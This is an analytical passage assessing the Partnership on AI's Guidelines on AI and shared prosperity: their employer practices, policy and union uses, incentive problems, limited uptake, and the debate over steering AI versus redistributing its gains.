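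RPU16 concerns the extra work that AI creates when it falls short of what the vendor promised. PAI recommends that employers hold regular reviews with the people who use or oversee a system, then adjust their time and pay. If 100 agents each spend 20 minutes a day correcting automated call summaries, they do about 33 hours of extra work a day, the equivalent of about four full-time jobs. If their employer hasn't budgeted for this, the agents have to do the work unpaid or rush their other tasks.

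Under RPU17, employers should share the gains from higher productivity, since they decide on wages, hours, benefits and retraining. PAI believes employers can maintain or raise workers' share of revenue without reducing owners' returns in absolute terms. This works if revenue grows. For example, if a company spends 40% of its revenue on workers and AI brings in another $1 million, it can pay workers $400,000 more and have $600,000 left for the owners and the cost of the software.

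RPU17 doesn't work if the only gain from AI is a smaller payroll. In the earlier call-center example, with prices and volume unchanged, the company would have to keep spending $4 million on wages to maintain the workers' share. It would save nothing on labor and still have to pay for the AI. An employer in this position has the least reason to follow RPU17, even though its workers need it most.

### What if only one side complies?

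PAI tries to link the two lists through the market. Developers should ask customers to follow the Guidelines or something similar, preferably as a contractual obligation (RPC15), and employers should favor vendors that follow them (RPU11).

An employer can misuse a product that its developer designed responsibly. For example, a developer might design call-center software with optional advice, clear explanations and no individual rankings, but the employer can then order agents to follow every suggestion and discipline those who don't. In an endorsement on the Partnership on AI's website, Dunstan Allison-Hope of Business for Social Responsibility, a member of the steering committee, welcomed the separate practices for employers because employers' choices do so much to determine how AI affects workers.

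A contract term would give the developer some leverage, such as the right to withdraw the software. But the developer would have to find out about the breach and be willing to lose a customer. The workers, who would notice first, are not normally parties to the contract. RPC15 would be much stronger if PAI had recommended audits and a way for workers to complain directly to the developer.

An employer that buys from a careless vendor can restrict monitoring or pay for extra work, but it cannot undo the underpayment of the people who labeled the training data. It also needs more expertise of its own. PAI accepts that an employer may need less expertise for an off-the-shelf product whose developer follows the Guidelines and discloses labor impacts, and more for a heavily customized one.

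### Policymakers

The Partnership on AI suggests that governments could build the Job Impact Assessment into technical standards, risk management frameworks, AI regulation or existing labor law, so that companies have to assess and disclose their effects on jobs. Governments could also carry out the assessment themselves, for example when deciding on new rules, tax breaks or unemployment funds.

California has passed laws on some of the same problems, though without using PAI's checklist. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes four laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. This closely resembles RPU14, including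 PAI's warning that adding a human is not enough because people tend to defer to algorithms. If AI wholly or substantially caused a mass layoff, SB 951 requires employers to include information about AI in the advance notice that state law already required.

A layoff notice comes late, after the company has bought the system and decided whom to dismiss. PAI wants disclosure while people can still change the plan. Reporting after the fact is easier to legislate, however, and several other proposals take that route:

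- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, according to Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). The Senate referred it to committee in November 2025.
- New York's AI Labor Information Act would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce and business practices. In August 2026 its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it, as New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) records.

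GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of the total. That figure depends on what employers choose to say, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may prefer not to mention AI.

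The second use requires no legislation. For example, a county might be considering a tax break for a highly automated warehouse that would employ 300 people. If officials ran the assessment, they would also have to look at competitors, and might find that a nearby warehouse with 500 workers would probably shrink or close.

### Unions and workers

The Partnership on AI suggests four uses for workers and their organizations. Apart from the California case, the examples here are invented:

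- **Auditing systems.** Warehouse workers go through the signals for a new tracking system, find that it records trips to the bathroom (RS13), and raise this with management before the system goes live.
- **Bargaining.** A union turns RPU16 into a contract clause that guarantees paid time for correcting the AI's mistakes. Some jurisdictions give workers a formal say over technology, while in others the employer may refuse to discuss it.
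- **Training members.** A union teaches call-center agents to keep a record of every warning that the software sends them during a break (RS11).
- **Taking positions on policy.** The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored both SB 947 and SB 951.

The audit is the hardest of these for workers to do alone. They can see how a system affects them, but they may not know what data it collects or what the employer expects to save unless the developer and employer follow the disclosure practices the Guidelines set out for them.

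### Why would a company volunteer?

Some practices may well pay for themselves. PAI predicts "win-win-wins" for developers, employers and workers when a system's design starts from workers' needs, and a company that finds a flaw before launch saves money. Practices such as refusing a sale or keeping up the wage bill are harder to adopt because they cost money and bring no clear return. Klinova and Korinek addressed their 2021 framework partly to "ethically-minded companies", but a less ethically minded competitor can avoid the expense and charge lower prices.

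Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, go further and argue that competing firms may automate so much that they hurt their own profits. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the entire saving, but the worker then spends less, and all firms in the sector share the lost sales.

In their example, a task costs $100 in wages. AI does it for $30, saving the firm $70. The displaced worker makes up $30 of the lost income and would have spent half of the other $70 on the sector's products, so sales fall by $35. If the sector has ten firms, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of those sales. It therefore keeps automating harder tasks until the extra difficulty costs it $66.50 per task. The ten firms would earn more if they all stopped at $35, with roughly half as much automation.

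A voluntary agreement to stop there would not last, because each firm does better by breaking it whatever the others do. Retraining and giving workers a stake in the company reduce the problem, but only a tax on automation, here $31.50 per task, removes it. This result is theoretical, and the problem disappears if displaced workers soon find equally well-paid work. The result also concerns only the amount of automation, so it doesn't count against voluntary practices on explanations or grievance procedures. But it suggests that even well-informed companies with good intentions may be unable to limit job losses.

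The Partnership on AI (PAI) replies that it does not oppose profit and only wants companies to seek it responsibly. It concedes much of the objection when it acknowledges that investors may press companies to cut labor costs "no matter the societal price" and calls on investors and governments to help reward better behavior. Yet PAI provides no list of practices for investors.

Some investors have begun to press companies about AI. Makinde and Lee (2026), in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, count about 55 shareholder proposals on AI in the US and Canada in 2024 and 2025. The AFL-CIO asked Netflix and Apple to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow, and its proposals won 43.3% of the vote at Netflix and 37.5% at Apple. It withdrew similar proposals at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements with both companies.

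These are respectable results for requests to disclose information. It would be much harder to persuade shareholders to accept lower returns for the sake of wages. Many large technology companies also give some shares extra votes. For example, a proposal for a human rights assessment of Alphabet's targeted advertising won 37.7% of the independent vote but only 14.3% overall.

Governments can impose the same costs on every competitor, so that companies gain no advantage by ignoring the Guidelines' practices. Governments also face organized opposition. Xinhua reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

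## How were the Guidelines received, and have they been used?

The Partnership on AI printed 13 endorsements at the end of the Guidelines. Twelve came from members of the steering committee, and the other came from United for Respect, which another member co-founded. The endorsements show that people who had shaped the text were willing to vouch for it, but not what outsiders thought of it. The remaining ten members gave no endorsement, including Acemoglu, Silvers of the AFL-CIO, and all the members from Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind. This may mean little, since employees of large organizations often need permission to endorse anything.

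Some endorsers expected to put the Guidelines into practice. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI was pleased to help "refine and operationalize" them. Lama Nachman of Intel looked forward to helping test them, and United for Respect hoped to use them with workers to evaluate employers.

Andrew Kortina, a co-founder of the payments company Venmo, wrote a very different endorsement, which never mentions the Guidelines. He expected companies to cut staff because that is the easiest way to profit from AI, given their incentives and their weakness at retraining. He hoped that some policymakers were looking for ways to redistribute profits to the people who would need new jobs. Mishkin's offer of help makes sense only if companies can choose to use AI in ways that are better for workers, and Kortina seems to have doubted that many would do so.

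### Attention from outside

The Guidelines got some attention outside PAI's circle. In a January 2024 interview for the IMF's podcast, Bell argued that guidelines were needed to make AI's development serve humanity. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Displacement*, a page from the investor coalition ICCR, quotes the Guidelines in a passage on how hard it will be to assess AI's impact on low-wage workers. Neither the interview nor the page involved applying the checklist to an AI system.

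PAI also points out that OpenAI cited Bell's study of workers in the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's risks, and that Google DeepMind followed PAI's advice on data enrichment when it developed Gemini 1.0. Both are signs of influence, but they concern other PAI publications. OpenAI released the system card three months before the Guidelines came out.

The most important claim of use is the Partnership on AI's (PAI's) statement, in an announcement about its newer work, that the US Department of Labor used the Guidelines "as a north star" for the best practices on AI and workers that it issued in October 2024. The public record supports a weaker claim. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Acting Secretary Su unveils Artificial Intelligence Best Practices* (2024), the statement that the practices "build on" the Guidelines comes from PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, not the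 department. "North Star" is the department's own label for its first principle, that workers should have genuine input into workplace AI. The introduction to the best practices, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, credits contributions from workers, unions, researchers, employers and developers, but names no organization.

The two texts have much in common. Both ask developers to document harm to job quality, provide good jobs for the people who review training data, and consider contracts that prohibit risky uses. The department went further by recommending independent audits and publication of the results. But such ideas were already widespread by then. The Guidelines' bibliography, for example, lists a 2023 impact assessment from the Institute for the Future of Work that was designed to involve workers. PAI may well have influenced the department,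 but we can't tell how much from the overlap alone.

Its influence, if any, was short-lived. The practices were not binding, even on employers that committed to the principles, and a new administration took office three months later. In February 2025, the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) reported that the department had removed the document from its website. In April, another law firm, Mintz (2025), wrote that it was still available, "at least for now". The department may have restored it in between, or the firms may have checked different pages.

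### Companies and unions

No completed Job Impact Assessment is known to have been made public. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done one, since a company has little reason to publish a list of the ways its product might harm workers, and a union might keep its assessment confidential during negotiations. No company is known to have made the commitment in RPC1 or RPU1 to disclose severe risks. This is slightly stronger evidence that none has, because those commitments are supposed to be public.

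The clearest use of the Guidelines is in a project on listening to employees. With funding from the Ford Foundation, PAI joined the business network Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose (CECP) and the consultancy Provoc to run a "community of practice" for senior managers. CECP's *Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose and Partners Lead Cross-Sector Collaboration* (2025) announced a scorecard based on both the Guidelines and a Provoc framework. Companies use it to rate themselves in five areas, including employee inclusion, safety and how they collect feedback. The scorecard therefore reflects the Guidelines' advice on worker participation, but none of the five areas covers labor demand or workers' share of revenue.

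As examples of results, CECP cites an unnamed technology firm that created five training programs after its listening sessions and an unnamed manufacturer that carried out a company-wide "AI baseline assessment". Ciara McMenamin, a lawyer at the data and AI company EXL, called the project "an additional change management tool". Change management usually means helping staff adjust to a decision that managers have already made, whereas under the Guidelines workers are supposed to help make the decision.

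In June 2026 PAI published case studies of two participants. *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits* describes how IBM interviewed employees about how they wanted AI used in their jobs, and how EXL developed a survey of 5,500 of its more than 65,000 staff about its rules for AI. PAI reports that clear rules improved both compliance and innovation at EXL. Its evidence came from interviews with the companies' managers, who had good reason to describe the exercise as a success. PAI's summary mentions no Job Impact Assessment at either company, and no system that either one changed or dropped because workers objected.

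Unions have won firmer commitments. Partnership on AI's *Seeking Worker Input in the Use of AI* covers three unions that won AI-related job protections for about 30,000 people in the US, Italy and Ireland. PAI does not say that any of them used the Guidelines. It found that unions could build on existing labor law and older technology agreements, but might need outside help to design long-term protection against displacement. PAI wrote the checklist to help with this task, so a worked example from a real negotiation would be especially valuable.

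These employers and unions are probably unusual. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) found that companies do not demonstrate adequate protections for workers as AI reshapes jobs, and that few publicly commit to any framework for governing AI. Some may protect workers without saying so publicly, but their employees would then have trouble holding them to those protections.

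### No second version

The Partnership on AI (PAI) called the 2023 text "version 1" and intended to update it as AI changed and users sent in comments. More than three years later, PAI still presents the original text on its website and asks for help testing it. No second version appears to exist, and PAI has not published the promised library of examples in any form that would help an assessor fill in the 28 signals.

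PAI has instead turned to a broader initiative, Shaping Economic Futures in the AI Era, which will use scenarios from a partner organization, the Windfall Trust, to recommend actions for policymakers and others. Its steering committee has 19 members, including the chief economist of OpenAI, Anthropic's head of economics and the head of the AFL-CIO's technology institute. Two members, Korinek and Arturo Franco (formerly of Mastercard), also sat on the steering committee for the Guidelines. PAI says uncertainty about AI's path has grown since 2023, so planning has to allow for several outcomes. A checklist that covers one product at a time cannot do that, though a company deciding whether to buy a particular system still needs something like it.

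### Steering AI or sharing its profits

Kortina's endorsement raises the main dispute about the approach, between people who want to steer AI toward uses that create good jobs and those who expect AI to replace people whatever anyone recommends, and would rather tax and distribute the gains. PAI left universal basic income out of the first version of the Guidelines, while accepting that a global system of redistribution might matter in the longer term. It argued that in the short to medium term, influence over labor demand would give communities some control over how quickly and deeply AI affects them, and who gains or loses.

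Bell had put the political case more bluntly in 2021, when she and Klinova presented their Agenda at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In GovAI's transcript, *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, Korinek asked about a future in which machines do every job for less than a person needs to live on. Bell replied that persuading an important subset of companies to accept slightly lower profits would be easier than introducing large-scale redistribution, even within one country. Redistribution needs functioning democratic governments, she said, and many were backsliding. Klinova noted that even the boldest proposals for a basic income offered only about $10,000 to $13,000 a year.

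Klinova (2023), in *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, added an international argument. A government might one day tax its AI companies enough to support all its citizens, but under prevailing norms it could refuse to share any of the revenue with people abroad. An Indian call-center agent who loses a job to American software has no claim on American tax revenue. This is probably the best argument for steering, and it applies to many of the workers Bell studied.

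Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University, raised several difficulties at the 2021 event, including the question of how many companies would regulate themselves. In a survey he had helped run, about 60% of AI start-ups said they had adopted ethical principles, and those working closely with a large technology company were more likely to have done so. He suggested persuading the large companies first. The survey is only mildly encouraging, because adopting principles is much easier than giving up a profitable product.

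Seamans also doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether a technology would replace workers or help them, so he opposed taxing the ones that looked likely to replace them. Klinova largely agreed that this was hard to predict, because early research can lead to many different products and an employer can use the same tool to help staff or to watch them.

In her 2023 article, Klinova called this objection "well-founded" and answered it by looking at incentives. Rich countries tend to tax software and machines more lightly than labor. If a worker earns $50,000 and the employer pays another $4,000 in payroll tax, a system that does the same work for $52,000 is worth buying, even though it costs more than the worker's salary. AI researchers also tend to measure progress by whether a model matches human performance, and have few benchmarks for how well it assists a person. Governments could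 correct the tax bias, and researchers could build better benchmarks, without predicting what any one product will do.

This answer works, but it supports tax reform and new benchmarks better than it supports the Job Impact Assessment, in which users do judge one product at a time.

### Bell and Korinek's combination

Four months after the Guidelines appeared, Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, proposed short-term efforts to steer AI toward working with people, strengthen workers' power, and stop tax codes from rewarding automation. In the longer term, they would also distribute the surplus that AI generates and prevent a few AI companies from dominating the market.

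Bell and Korinek feared that inequality and weakened democracy would reinforce each other, with inequality giving the wealthy more political influence and feeding corruption, populism and public discontent. In their 2024 summary of the essay, they warned that a shock such as mass displacement by AI could greatly speed this up. They recommended political reforms alongside the economic ones, such as public campaign financing and letting citizens allocate part of public budgets. If work became scarce, they wanted governments not to make social support conditional on having a job.

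The loop is a good reason to limit inequality early, but it is also a reason not to leave redistribution until later. If displacement weakens democracy, governments will be least able to share the gains when people most need them to. It would be safer to set up the taxes and payment systems beforehand, even if the first payments were small. Bell's doubts about redistribution also apply to much of the short-term program, since tax reform and stronger labor law need a functioning legislature too. Voluntary action by companies avoids that problem but has produced few results so far.

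More recent proposals also mix the two approaches. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues for a "people with purpose preference", under which national policy would steer AI toward better jobs and create new forms of work where old ones disappear. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports the launch of RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit with more than $500 million for education and training. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, and it is also exploring corporate tax changes that would keep people in work. Those tax changes may matter more than the training because, as Klinova put it in 2021, retraining is a losing battle if the number of good jobs is shrinking.

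### What has happened to jobs so far

Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about whether AI has reduced employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* compares several of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, with little change among older ones. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a government survey and found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. Both results could be true, because the survey has a much smaller sample and provides little evidence about narrow age groups. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, which is early for generative AI to have caused it.

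SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, concludes that AI's effects on jobs are more nuanced than talk of a "jobs apocalypse" suggests, though AI may be weakening demand for young white-collar workers. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026. Human resources executives say they see AI's effects more in merged roles and in positions that companies decide not to fill. Columbia SIPA (2026) similarly finds that AI's impact on workers is uneven and often doesn't show up in aggregate data.

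The Guidelines have a gap if companies mostly cut jobs by not hiring, because most of the recommendations on participation assume that a company can find the affected workers and talk to them. PAI does count people looking for work among those affected, and RS15 covers the loss of apprenticeships. But nobody knows which graduate would have got a job that was never advertised, and a current employee might welcome a system that does the work of a junior colleague who was never hired. An assessor would have to bring in job seekers, colleges or a union that represents the whole occupation.

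People who still have jobs are worried as well. Partnership on AI's *AI is Reshaping our Jobs* (December 2025) reports that participants in the sessions with CECP and Provoc were deeply concerned about job security and demands for efficiency, though some were excited about handing over menial tasks. PAI now holds that employers and workers should decide together how to use AI. It also makes a business case, citing research that AI raises productivity only if employees want to use it. That argument is persuasive for tools that employees operate, but much less so for a system that needs no operator.

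Bell has commented publicly on AI and jobs less often since she took charge of all PAI's programs. Her essay with Korinek and its 2024 summary appear to be her latest detailed statements on the subject, and other staff wrote PAI's recent posts about labor.

### Agents that do whole tasks

AI agents carry out whole tasks with little supervision, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that some researchers expect them to become "drop-in remote workers". The idea of steering AI is harder to apply to such agents than to the monitoring software and annotation tools in Bell's study.

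Suppose that a company has 100 employees and gives part of their work to agents. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agents cost nothing, labor is the company's only expense, and customers get the whole saving through lower prices. The number of people it then needs depends on how strongly customers respond:

| Share of work done by agents | Employees needed if customers respond weakly (elasticity 0.5) | Employees needed if customers respond strongly (elasticity 2) |
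|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 111 |
| 50% | 71 | 200 |
| 90% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 1,000 is unrealistic, since sales would have to grow a hundredfold, but the table shows how much more a wrong guess about customers matters as agents take on more of the work. Cheaper AI can increase the demand for people as long as they do some essential part of a job. The table also shows that steering stops working once agents do the whole job, because lower prices then bring in more customers but no more jobs.

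Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a similar result for the whole economy. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports their finding that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and machines reach it. Steering is more urgent before machines reach that limit, because slower displacement gives people and institutions time to adjust. Afterward, only redistribution would support people who depend on wages.

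General-purpose AI agents also shift much of the choice between assisting workers and replacing them from developers to employers, because the same product can be used for either in a call center. That makes the lack of an employers' version of RPC7, on preferring complements to substitutes, a more serious gap. Filling it would be a good place to start if PAI ever writes a second version.
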